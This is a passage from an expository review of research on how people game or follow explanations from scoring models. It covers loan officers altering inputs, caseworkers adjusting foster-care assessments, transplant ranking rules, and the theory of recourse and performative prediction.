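Players in the Alien Zoo learned from feedback on their own choices, whereas an operator usually learns from other people's cases. The experiments in Celar and Byrne (2023), *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, are closer to the operator's situation. Participants saw 16 cases, each with an app's verdict and an explanation, and then judged 16 new cases without help. For some participants, the app determined whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Others saw the same cases with technical labels in place of the familiar ones, and the app determined whether a chemical was safe to handle. Half of the explanations were counterfactual, for example that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The other half gave the same information causally,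 for example that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach.

In the first experiment, 177 people had to predict the app's verdicts. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones but predicted equally well with both. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% of the time about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves, and chose whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their choices agreed with the app somewhat more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but this advantage appeared only when the app's verdict was favourable. When the verdict was unfavourable, causal explanations led to more agreement. Celar and Byrne suspect that an explanation is more effective when it mentions the bad result explicitly.

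In the last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app's verdicts and explanations were reversed, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. In this study, "accuracy" means agreement with the app, even when the app is wrong. For alcohol, agreement fell to 42% and 43% because people relied on what they already knew about drinking. They knew little about the chemicals, and agreement was 52% and 53%, close to guessing. The wording of the explanation made no difference in either experiment.

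The last result is mildly reassuring. People seem to discount an explanation that contradicts what they know, which may also be why few of Tom's friends strongly recommended the penthouse. But the alcohol explanations were absurd, and an explanation that mentions an effect feature usually isn't, because the feature does go with the outcome, as a cough does with infection. The experiments also had no group that saw the verdicts without explanations, so they compare two wordings but don't measure what either adds.

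John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, did include such a group. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw a transparent model, which gives points for each feature and bases its decision on the total. The third group saw the features ranked by how much each had contributed to the refusal, and the fourth received two counterfactual explanations, one about the size of the loan and one about its length. Two test questions then asked how to change the application to improve its chances, and two asked how the algorithm would respond to changes in other features. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

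| Explanation | How to change the verdict (out of 2) | Effect of other features (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Transparent points system | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Ranking of features | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 1.05 | 0.56 |

Counterfactual explanations doubled the score on the first test and lowered it on the second. John-Mathews suggests that they drew attention to the two features they mentioned and away from the rest of the model. That is enough for an applicant who wants a loan, but an overseer needs to know how the model treats cases she has not seen. Many explanations of different cases might make up for the narrowness of each one, as the repeated feedback in the Alien Zoo may have done. John-Mathews gave each person only one set of explanations and presents the results as preliminary.

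The first test also illustrates how easily researchers can count gaming as success. John-Mathews calls the property it measures actionability, and the model determines which answers are right. One right answer was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000. Owing more seems unlikely to make someone a safer borrower, and people without an explanation may have done badly partly because they reasonably assumed that a smaller loan is easier to get. Even the counterfactual group did little better than someone guessing at random between the two substantive answers, who would score 1 on average.

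### Misjudged feature weights

Most theory in strategic classification assumes that people who know a model respond to it in the best possible way. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this assumption with 100 people in the United States. Each participant advised a relative applying to college on how to spend ten hours of preparation. A bar chart showed the true weights an AI system gave to each feature of the application. Some participants saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter, and others saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile as well. The weights were either similar or very unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and any further hour by 1.

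With two features of similar weight, 21 of 27 people divided their hours in a way that gave the highest possible score. Only 5 of 24 did so with two unequal features, and only 1 of 24 with four unequal features. In both unequal cases, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important feature. People spent about six hours on it when there were two features, and about four hours when there were four features. With four features, 18 of the 24 people put time into the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted.

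Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a known tendency to underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones. They also note that some people may dislike leaving a feature untouched. Participants may also have been thinking of real colleges. Someone who doubts that an interview is worth four times as much effort as everything else may be ignoring the chart and giving better advice. Participants were paid a flat $16 an hour, so they lost no money by departing from the best score.

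A counterfactual explanation might reduce such errors because it gives the reader a target value, so they don't have to do the arithmetic, but nobody in this study received such an explanation. The results suggest that models that assume applicants calculate perfectly overstate how efficiently real applicants would game a classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that applicants' mistakes can still hurt the institution, for instance when many qualified people fall just short of the cut-off because they worked on the wrong thing.

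### The missing experiment

A direct test would pay people for a favourable verdict, show some of them counterfactual explanations, leave them free to game or to improve, and measure the true outcome separately. A brief search of the literature up to late 2026 found no such experiment, though it may have missed one. None of the studies above is close to this design. In the Alien Zoo, the best players earned a bonus for a favourable output, but that output was also the true outcome, so the two could not be measured separately. Most of the other studies asked people to imagine a situation and gave them no stake in the verdict.

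User studies of recourse tools have the same gap. In *GAM Coach* (2023), participants used software that tailors recourse plans to a person's preferences. Each chose a profile they felt comfortable pretending to be and saved the plans they found satisfactory. They could earn an extra dollar for giving good reasons for their choice. This is a sensible way to find out which plans people like, but it cannot show what they would do with a plan if a loan depended on it. The study also had no real borrowers, so it could not check repayments.

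The closest to a direct test is a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app that records how people use their phones and pays them according to what an algorithm predicts about them from that record. The app imitates digital lenders common in the region, which calculate credit scores from phone data. One message offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the algorithm predicted that they had a high income. Other messages offered rewards for other predictions, such as high intelligence. The researchers had separate data on these characteristics, so they could check the predictions.

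The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing it reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. In another part of the experiment, they paid people to change particular phone habits and estimated how hard each change was. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and text messages, which are cheap, changed more than calls. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much call length varied.

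This is good evidence that people who are paid to get a particular verdict from a model will game it more effectively once they know how it works. However, the disclosure described the rule, and a single counterfactual explanation reveals much less, though an operator sees many of them. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people choose between gaming and improvement, because participants could not earn the reward by becoming richer. Like most work on strategic classification, it assumes that the behaviour the algorithm measures does not affect the outcome, which is reasonable for phone habits and income over a few weeks.

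People who use real digital credit can either become safer borrowers or only appear safer to the lender. Björkegren and colleagues mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Some of those savers may have become safer borrowers as a result, and others may have kept money in the account only while the lender was checking it.

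## Do operators game the models they work with?

Operators enter data about other people as part of their job. The best evidence on how they respond to a model comes from a bank that kept every version of every application its loan officers typed in, mostly without the officers' knowledge. Studies of caseworkers and the experience of transplant doctors add to this evidence. None of these operators received counterfactual explanations. They worked out what would change the result by trial and error, asking colleagues or reading a published rule.

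### A bank that kept every attempt

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and a statistical model returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings up to 14. On 1 January 2009, worried about the economy, it moved the cut-off to 11. The system rejected any application with a worse rating. The officer could not overrule it, but could change the inputs and ask for a new rating.

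Officers ran 442,255 of these scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. A separate risk management system archived them all, and the officers generally did not know this.

The loan officers had good reasons to try again after a rejection. The bank paid them a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Once an officer had made a loan, another department took it over. Getting an application accepted earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving an accepted one by one notch. The bank ranked its officers against each other at least once a week and left their targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off. The main deterrent was that officers had to file documents such as salary certificates, and the bank later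 checked a random sample.

The officers could find the cut-off without knowing the model's formula, because they saw the rating and the verdict after every trial. The table shows the average number of trials by the rating an application received on its first trial.

| First rating | Cut-off at 14 (until December 2008) | Cut-off at 11 (from January 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 (rejected) |
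| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 (rejected) |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 (rejected) |
| 15 | 3.23 (rejected) | 2.73 (rejected) |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 in the first period, and between 11 and 12 in the second. Messier paperwork among weaker applicants would not explain why the jump moved with the cut-off. For ratings of 1 to 10, which the bank accepted in both periods, the number of trials hardly changed. After adjusting for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found that a first rejection was associated with about 30% more trials.

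They also compared the first and last versions of each application. After a first rejection, the rating improved by about 0.6 notches on average, compared with 0.02 notches after a first acceptance. The improvement came from the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and liabilities, which officers typed in. The parts based on an outside credit score, on age and sex, and on the customer's history with the bank barely moved. Officers also ran slightly fewer trials for existing customers, for whom more of the rating came from records they could not edit.

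Of the roughly 35,000 applications that failed their first trial, only about 16% had passed by their last. Some officers presumably accepted the result, and others tried and failed to change it.

### One application, five trials

Berg and colleagues print the log of one application for a €4,000 loan, from the afternoon of 4 May 2009. The officer left the applicant's assets and monthly costs unchanged throughout.

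| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | It passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | The system rejected it |
| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | The officer accepted it |

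The officer first tried a slightly higher income, which was not enough. He then cut the debt by €13,000 to €10,000, and the application passed. Perhaps he had second thoughts, because he turned the application down himself and entered a debt of €19,000. When the system rejected that, he went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The last four trials took less than two minutes. Berg and colleagues conclude that the final figure was clearly not the correction of an earlier mistake. A customer might have produced a bank statement showing a smaller debt, but that would not explain why the officer entered €19,000 in between.

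The officer did a counterfactual search by hand. He changed one input at a time, held the rest fixed and learned that the application would pass with liabilities of €10,000 but not with €19,000. A counterfactual explanation would have given him the exact threshold after the first rejection. He already had the motive and the access, so the explanation would mainly have saved him time. It would also have reduced the trials in the log from five to two and shown him the smallest false change that worked, which might be harder for an auditor to spot than a debt that shrinks by more than half.

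### Correction, judgement or gaming

An officer who changes an entry after a rejection may be fixing a typing error. Some re-entry is clearly routine, since even applicants with the best possible rating, whom the bank was going to accept anyway, averaged about 1.5 trials. The officer may also adjust a number because he knows something favourable about the applicant that the model leaves out and believes the applicant should be accepted, or because he wants the fee.

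Default rates can help to distinguish honest corrections from manipulation. Suppose an officer lowers an applicant's liabilities and her rating goes from 12 to 11. If the new figure is true, she should repay as reliably as others rated 11. If it is false, her rating should still be 12, and a group of borrowers like her should default more often than those correctly rated 11. If the officer entered a false figure because of sound private knowledge about the applicant, a group of such borrowers should default no more often than others rated 11. It is therefore useful to compare loans that reached the same final rating after few trials with those that reached it after many.

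Berg and colleagues made this comparison for defaults within a year of the loan.

| Loans | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| All, until December 2008 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Final rating of 14, until December 2008 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Among loans with the same rating, the difference in default rates between those with and without extra trials was statistically significant only at the last rating the bank accepted, where extra trials could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Two notches safer than that, the difference was half a percentage point in the first period and slightly negative in the second. If extra trials went with more defaults only because people with complicated finances need more corrections and are worse at repaying, the same pattern should have appeared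 at the safer ratings too.

A regression on all the loans gives the overall size of the effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials, from 1 to 2.63, went with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. The average default rate was 2.49%, so this is a relative increase of 12% to 16%. (The paper's introduction puts it at 10% to 15%.)

Other details point to gaming. Defaults were more common when officers had spent less time on each trial. They were also more common when officers had lowered the liabilities and costs they entered. An officer needed documents to add income or assets, but could lower liabilities and costs by leaving some out. The first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not, although it should have if the later figures had been more accurate.

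The results are also evidence against the defence that officers were using good judgement to help applicants whom the model underrated. If that were mostly what they were doing, those borrowers would not have defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Some officers may well have done this, since the test describes groups and cannot classify individual loans, and the customer with the €10,000 entry may have repaid in full.

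The journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), also draws on almost 250,000 applications and reaches the same main conclusion. It reports that manipulation was widespread among the officers and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

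Some banks have a second employee check the inputs. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015), loan officers proposed credit ratings for small businesses, and separate credit officers had to approve them. The loan officers inflated the ratings, and the credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that the credit officers were least likely to correct. They had apparently learned how their colleagues would react, much as the officers in the first bank learned how the model would.

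### Pay without a cut-off

Every officer at the European bank worked under the same bonus scheme, so the data cannot show what they would have done on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied one of the largest commercial banks in the United States, where only the pay changed. In 2005, the bank put about half of its small-business loan officers in New England on a new contract that cut their fixed salary to 80% of its previous level and added a bonus for the amount they lent, the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. The rest kept their fixed salary. An officer's group depended on which of two old personnel databases he was in, and the two groups' applications and decisions had been similar the year before.

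These officers had more discretion than those at the European bank. They interviewed each business owner, gave the application their own risk rating and sat on the branch committee that approved or refused it. The computer suggested terms, but officers didn't have to get an application past an automatic cut-off to earn their bonuses.

The bank had hoped the bonus would bring in new customers. Officers on the new contract did not attract noticeably more applications, but they made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. About 17% of the loans they approved were for more than the applicant requested, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. Defaults rose by 24%, and the bank ended the pilot early in 2006.

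The approved borrowers looked no worse on paper than before, as their outside credit scores, the officers' own risk ratings and the interest rates did not change significantly. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information, meaning what they knew about an applicant beyond the recorded figures. With the bonus, outside credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in the approval decision, and the officers' own risk ratings hardly counted at all.

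The two researchers had first interpreted the experiment as evidence of manipulation. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), reported that officers on the bonus gave better risk ratings, especially to borderline applicants, and that these ratings counted for more in the decision. The 2017 revision no longer finds an improvement in the ratings, and finds that they counted for less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that officers falsified anything. In both versions, paying for volume led to more loans and more defaults, with defaults rising 28% in the 2014 version and 24% in the 2017 version.

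Default rates are also a limited test of gaming. Borrowers at both banks did worse than their records suggested, but officers at one bank had probably changed the records, while those at the other may have recorded everything correctly and ignored what else they knew. Only the European bank's log of trials makes it possible to tell the difference. The pay experiment is also a warning for an institution that wants to know whether explanations cause gaming, because outcomes can get worse while scores stay steady, even if nobody changes the inputs.

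### Caseworkers and foster payments

Child welfare workers in one Midwestern US state must complete a 104-item assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) for each foster child when the child enters a placement and every six months afterwards. They rely mainly on what the foster parents tell them. The assessment's original purpose was to help the people around a child discuss her needs and plan her care. The state now also feeds the answers into an algorithm that recommends mental health services, sets the level of foster home the child should live in, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents, with higher payments for children with greater needs.

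In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) describe how staff at one agency used CANS. They observed 55 meetings over eight months and interviewed 20 staff members, 17 of whom recognized CANS as the "rate-setting tool". After a caseworker enters the scores, the algorithm returns an amount of money. If the foster parents think the amount is too low, the caseworker changes the scores until it rises.

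The payment has no single cut-off for caseworkers to find. They knew which direction to move the scores in, and they saw the resulting amount. New staff learned the rest from colleagues. According to Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, who draw on two years of observation, this included how to get a higher payment without raising suspicion. (Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, likewise made a shared game of learning how their own child welfare tool behaved.)

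Unlike the loan officers, these caseworkers earned no commission. One of their motives was to keep children where they were, because good foster homes are scarce and children who move repeatedly tend to do badly. A caseworker who loses a foster family over money may therefore harm the child. "Money is the key part of these decisions," one supervisor told the researchers. Staff also considered the basic rate too low, and they were under pressure from some foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and expected the same for the next.

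Staff also raised scores because of how the formula works. It uses only the previous 30 days of behaviour. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide full-time care. Staff could not record this predictable need on the form, so they raised the scores in advance. The formula also cuts the payment when a child gets better, so foster parents who take a child to therapy and help her settle down can end up with less money than those who make no effort.

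Raising these scores is gaming by the definition used here, because the child's needs remain the same. But the assessment exists for the child's benefit, and a false score may serve her better than a true one if it keeps her in a good home she would otherwise lose. Saxena and Guha call what the caseworkers do repair work, meaning extra labour to make a badly designed system function. Saxena and colleagues describe changing the inputs as the only way for caseworkers to regain the discretion they lost to the algorithm.

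The same answers determine the payment, the services and the level of care, so a caseworker who exaggerates a child's problems to raise the payment also makes the child appear to need more treatment. Saxena and Guha report that children are sent to services they do not need, and that the data no longer reflect their mental health. Staff sometimes change scores for reasons that have little to do with helping anyone. When the algorithm recommends a residential care centre and none has room, they alter the scores and place the child in a home that is not equipped for her, and the record no longer shows the care she needs.

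Neither study set out to test whether such changes help children on balance. One could compare children whose scores rose after a dispute about pay with similar children whose scores did not, and count how often each group had to move in the following years. If the higher payments kept children in their placements, the first group should have moved less. The two studies show that caseworkers change scores and why they say they do it, but not how often they do it. Only two of the 20 people whom Saxena and Guha interviewed were case managers, who deal with families directly. Most of the others supervised or advised case managers.

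### A pump that raises a patient's rank

Transplant doctors in the United States could read the cut-off in a published rule, so they did not need to search for it. In October 2018, the national system for allocating donor hearts went from three levels of urgency to six for adults waiting for a transplant. A patient's level depends largely on the treatment she is receiving. The rule was written by a committee rather than learned from data, but it uses inputs in a similar way to a model. Doctors tend to give the most intensive treatments to the sickest patients, so the treatment is a sign of how urgently someone needs a heart.

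One of these treatments is the intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that doctors thread into the main artery to support a failing heart. Under the old rules, a patient with a balloon pump and a closely monitored patient on high doses of heart-stimulating drugs could both qualify for the top level. The new rules put the pump at the second of six levels and the drugs at the third. If either treatment might suit a patient, the choice now affected her place in the queue. Doctors could also ask a review board for an exception if they believed a patient's level understated her urgency. After the change, more patients joined the waiting list with balloon pumps, and requests for exceptions rose.

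In terms of the causal models described earlier, the pump is partly an effect feature. Severe illness leads doctors to use it, and inserting one in a patient who would have managed on drugs raises her rank without increasing her need for a transplant. Unlike a false entry in a loan form, it is also a real treatment. It can keep a patient alive, but can also cause bleeding or cut off the blood supply to a leg. A doctor who chooses the pump may be treating the patient, improving her rank or doing both, and may not be able to say how much each reason mattered.

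The rise in pumps and exceptions therefore does not prove gaming. Some patients may have needed a pump all along, and the rule may have prompted their doctors to act sooner. An exception request openly asks for human judgement where the rule does not fit, and the new rule may have fitted some patients badly. Doctors also have a duty to their own patients, and many would see making the best case for them as part of the job. But each heart can go to only one patient, so a doctor who raises a patient's rank may make a sicker patient at another hospital wait longer, whereas a caseworker who raises a payment spends the state's money.

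Survival could help separate treatment from gaming, as defaults did for the bank, but it is harder to interpret. The rank is supposed to reflect the risk of dying without a transplant. If doctors began to insert pumps in healthier patients, patients with pumps should have become less likely to die while waiting. But a higher rank also shortens the wait, which leaves less time in which to die, so researchers have to compare the risk of death per day on the list. The pump itself may also lower that risk. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking blood pressure and heart function just before doctors inserted the pump. If patients who received pumps after October 2018 had better measurements than those who received them earlier, doctors had lowered their threshold for using the pump.

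Survival after the transplant could easily be a misleading measure of gaming's effects. Healthier patients tend to do better after surgery, so if gaming had sent hearts to people who needed them less urgently, survival rates might have improved.

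## What happens to the model when many people follow its explanations?

One caseworker who raises one child's scores hardly changes the data behind an algorithm. But if thousands of people act on a model's explanations, the model is applied to a different population from the one it was trained on. It may then make more mistakes, and once the institution refits it, the new version may reject people who did what the old explanations recommended. Researchers have studied these effects with theorems and simulations, so their findings depend heavily on what they assume about people.

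### More errors from an unchanged model

In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare a model's error rate before and after people follow its advice, keeping the model fixed. Their main theorem concerns the most accurate possible classifier for the original population, which accepts everyone whose chance of a good outcome is at least 50%. The closest accepted profile to a refused applicant therefore lies on the decision boundary, where the chance is exactly 50%. Errors are most common there because either decision is wrong about half the time.

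Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would default. The other 100 would have repaid, so the bank makes 100 errors. All 1,000 then follow their explanations, and the bank accepts them. In what Fokkema and colleagues call the defiant case, the applicants' features change but their chances of repaying do not, so 900 default and the bank makes 900 errors. In the compliant case, each applicant becomes as likely to repay as people who had the new profile all along. At the decision boundary, that chance is 50%, so 500 default and the bank makes 500 errors.

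The same reasoning works for any group. If a share p of the refused applicants would have repaid, the error rate among them goes from p to 1 − p in the defiant case and to one half in the compliant case. The best possible classifier refuses only people whose chance of repaying is below 50%, so p is below one half and the error rate rises in both cases. Mixed responses give a rate between the two, so if half of the 1,000 applicants respond in each way, the bank makes 700 errors.

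The defiant case is gaming as defined earlier, though Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word because people may follow advice in good faith. Gaming unsurprisingly makes a model less accurate. The compliant case is more surprising, and one could object that the advice isn't harmful, since 500 of these people can now repay a loan, up from 100.

A correct refusal counts as much towards accuracy as a loan that the borrower repays. Before the advice, the bank was right about 900 people and lent to none of them. A cut-off of 50% makes financial sense if a repaid loan earns as much as a default costs, and in that case the bank breaks even on the 1,000 new borrowers, just as it did when it lent them nothing. In the defiant case, it loses as much as 800 repaid loans would earn. So the bank has no financial reason to object to compliant applicants, even though its accuracy has fallen. It is less clear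 whether the applicants are better off, since 400 more of them can now repay, but 500 have taken on a debt they will default on.

The result also depends on the cut-off. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would require a higher chance of repayment. With a cut-off of 90%, compliant applicants would stop at 90%, and 100 of the 1,000 would default, no more errors than before. The defiant case would still produce 900 defaults at any cut-off. So the theorem gives a good reason to distrust advice that only just gets people accepted, but it is a weaker argument against helping people improve.

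A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also move its decision boundary in advance. Suppose it uses a linear model, and only people within a certain distance of the boundary act on their explanations. The bank can shift the boundary by that distance, so that the same people get loans as if it had given no advice. In the defiant case, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate the bank can reach is the same with and without advice, and the only difference is that some borrowers have to do pointless work first. In the compliant case, the shift can lower the error rate, because some borrowers whom the bank would previously have accepted as they were must become safer before they get the loan.

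Fokkema and colleagues tested the compliant case with ten types of classifier on three artificial datasets. On two, every classifier made more errors after people followed the advice. With gradient-boosted trees, the error rate on one of these rose from 7% to 25%. On the third, where one class forms a ring around the other, most differences were too small to be certain, but logistic regression's error rate fell from 52% to 36%. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, and here the boundary cut through the inner circle, so many people who moved to the boundary landed where good outcomes were common.

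The results on real data were more mixed. On US census records, using the search of Wachter and colleagues, error rates rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from about 16% to between 27% and 38% for five neural networks. They fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees but rose from 18% to 76% for a simple method called naive Bayes. The best possible classifier's error rate could not exceed 50% in the compliant case, so the naive Bayes boundary must have been in a region where bad outcomes were common. On a credit dataset with only 7% bad outcomes, several classifiers did worse than accepting everyone, and the estimates were too noisy to show a clear direction. Fokkema and colleagues also had to train another model to estimate how changing people's features would affect their outcomes, so even these results are partly simulated.

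### A limited number of places

A bank may be able to lend to everyone who reaches its cut-off score, but an employer can hire only as many people as it has jobs. Jabbari's *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) points out that when places are limited, advice can fail even if the scoring model never changes. Suppose a company interviews its 100 best applicants, and the last of them scores 0.51. It tells the rejected applicants that 0.51 would have been enough. If 200 of them reach that score and reapply, at least half will miss out, and the cut-off will rise if the other applicants are as strong as before. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also describes candidates who reach the advised score but miss the new cut-off.

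Even if all 200 applicants become better engineers, the company has better candidates to choose from but still only 100 interviews to offer. Jabbari proposes choosing which people get advice and what score each should aim for. In his experiments, individual targets could make the advice succeed more often, but following it would take more effort.

### What repeated refitting leads to

Institutions often refit a model when their data change. People then respond to the new model, which changes the data again, and the institution refits once more. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this loop, which includes strategic classification as a special case. It calls a prediction performative if acting on the prediction changes what it predicts.

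Write θ for the model's parameters, 𝒟(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses that model, and ℓ(θ) for the loss, a measure of the model's error on one case. Each round of refitting picks the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(\theta)\bigr]$$

A model is performatively stable if refitting on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the other model would itself produce:

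$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\bigl[\ell(\theta)\bigr],\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(\theta)\bigr]$$

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups of borrowers. If predictions had no influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. But a favourable prediction brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier. Each percentage point that the bank's prediction is above 50% raises the actual repayment rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The bank first predicts 70% for the first group, and 74% repay. It refits and predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. With further refitting,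 the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the actual repayment rate, so that model is stable.

The model with the lowest squared error predicts a repayment rate of about 83% for the stronger group, but only about 77% then repay. The exaggerated prediction pushes the repayment rate further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict and lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. For the weaker group, the model predicts about 17%, and about 23% repay, compared with 25% under the stable model. The model is "optimal" only in the sense that the bank's predictions have the lowest possible error, which the bank achieves in this example partly by making weak borrowers more likely to default.

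Refitting does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a high value keeps the refitted model close to a single best answer. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below one. In the loan example, the distance shrinks to a fifth with each refit, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

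If people react too strongly, the model can go back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Refitting then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no stable model exists. A forecast of heavy traffic would behave like this if it made every driver avoid the road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss or the data violates any of the theorem's conditions. When all the conditions hold and the loss does not change too abruptly with the data, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

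Perdomo and colleagues also used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender. People could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, but this did not change their outcomes, so every change was gaming. The model settled within a few rounds of refitting when people reacted weakly to it, but not when they reacted strongly.

A stable model can still be bad for applicants. Everyone might pad the same feature every year, and the institution might discount it by the right amount. The predictions would then be as accurate as the padded data allow, but people would have to keep padding just to avoid falling behind.

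### Refused a second time

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study how refitting a model affects applicants. They call advice performatively valid if an applicant who follows it and is accepted by the original model would also be accepted by the best possible model refitted on data that include people like her. This must hold whatever their share of the new data.

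Their central result is a test of whether advice remains valid. Suppose the company knows an applicant's current features and then learns that she acquired them by following advice. The advice remains valid if the company learns nothing more about her skill from this. König and colleagues prove that, if no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, advice can fail the test in only two ways. The advice may be to change an effect feature, or it may depend on one, for example because the model used an effect feature to decide whom to refuse.

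The software company from earlier, which predicts skill (Y) from practice (X) and contributions (Z), illustrates the problem with changing effect features. König and colleagues use the same three equations for a psychiatric patient who wants to spend a day outside the hospital. The company's score is (X + Z)/2, and the cut-off is 0. Suppose that every refused applicant now raises her contributions just enough to score 0, without becoming more skilled. The company later measures everyone's skill and refits its linear score. The new score is about

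$$X+0.48\,Z-0.47$$

The applicant who had X = −1 and raised Z from −1 to 1 scored 0 under the old model. Under the new model she scores −0.99, almost exactly her expected skill of −1. The new model rejects nearly 99% of the people who followed the advice. If the company sends her another explanation, it will tell her that contributions of 3.1 would have been enough.

This can happen even when few people follow the advice. If 16% of the refused applicants pad their contributions, the new model's score is about 0.63X + 0.44Z − 0.07, and the model still refuses 91% of those applicants. Following the old advice put them exactly at the cut-off, so even a slightly stricter model refuses most of them.

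The refitted models also refuse some people who never padded anything. An applicant with X = −1 who reached Z = 1.5 through talent has an expected skill of 0.25. The old model accepted her, but both refitted models refuse her because her profile now resembles those of people who padded.

The result is different if refused applicants practise more. The gap between contributions and practice, Z − X, is talent (U_Y) plus the noise in contributions (U_Z). Extra practice raises X and Z equally, so the gap doesn't change, and half of it is still the best estimate of talent. Skill is practice plus talent, so the best prediction is still X + (Z − X)/2 = (X + Z)/2. The company has no reason to change its score, and the applicants who practised keep their places.

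### When advice on causes fails too

This worked because the gap gives the same information about talent before and after someone practises. König and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Half of the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Every applicant has a level of independence between 0 and 1, which the company cannot see. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their independence is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active there only if they are qualified.

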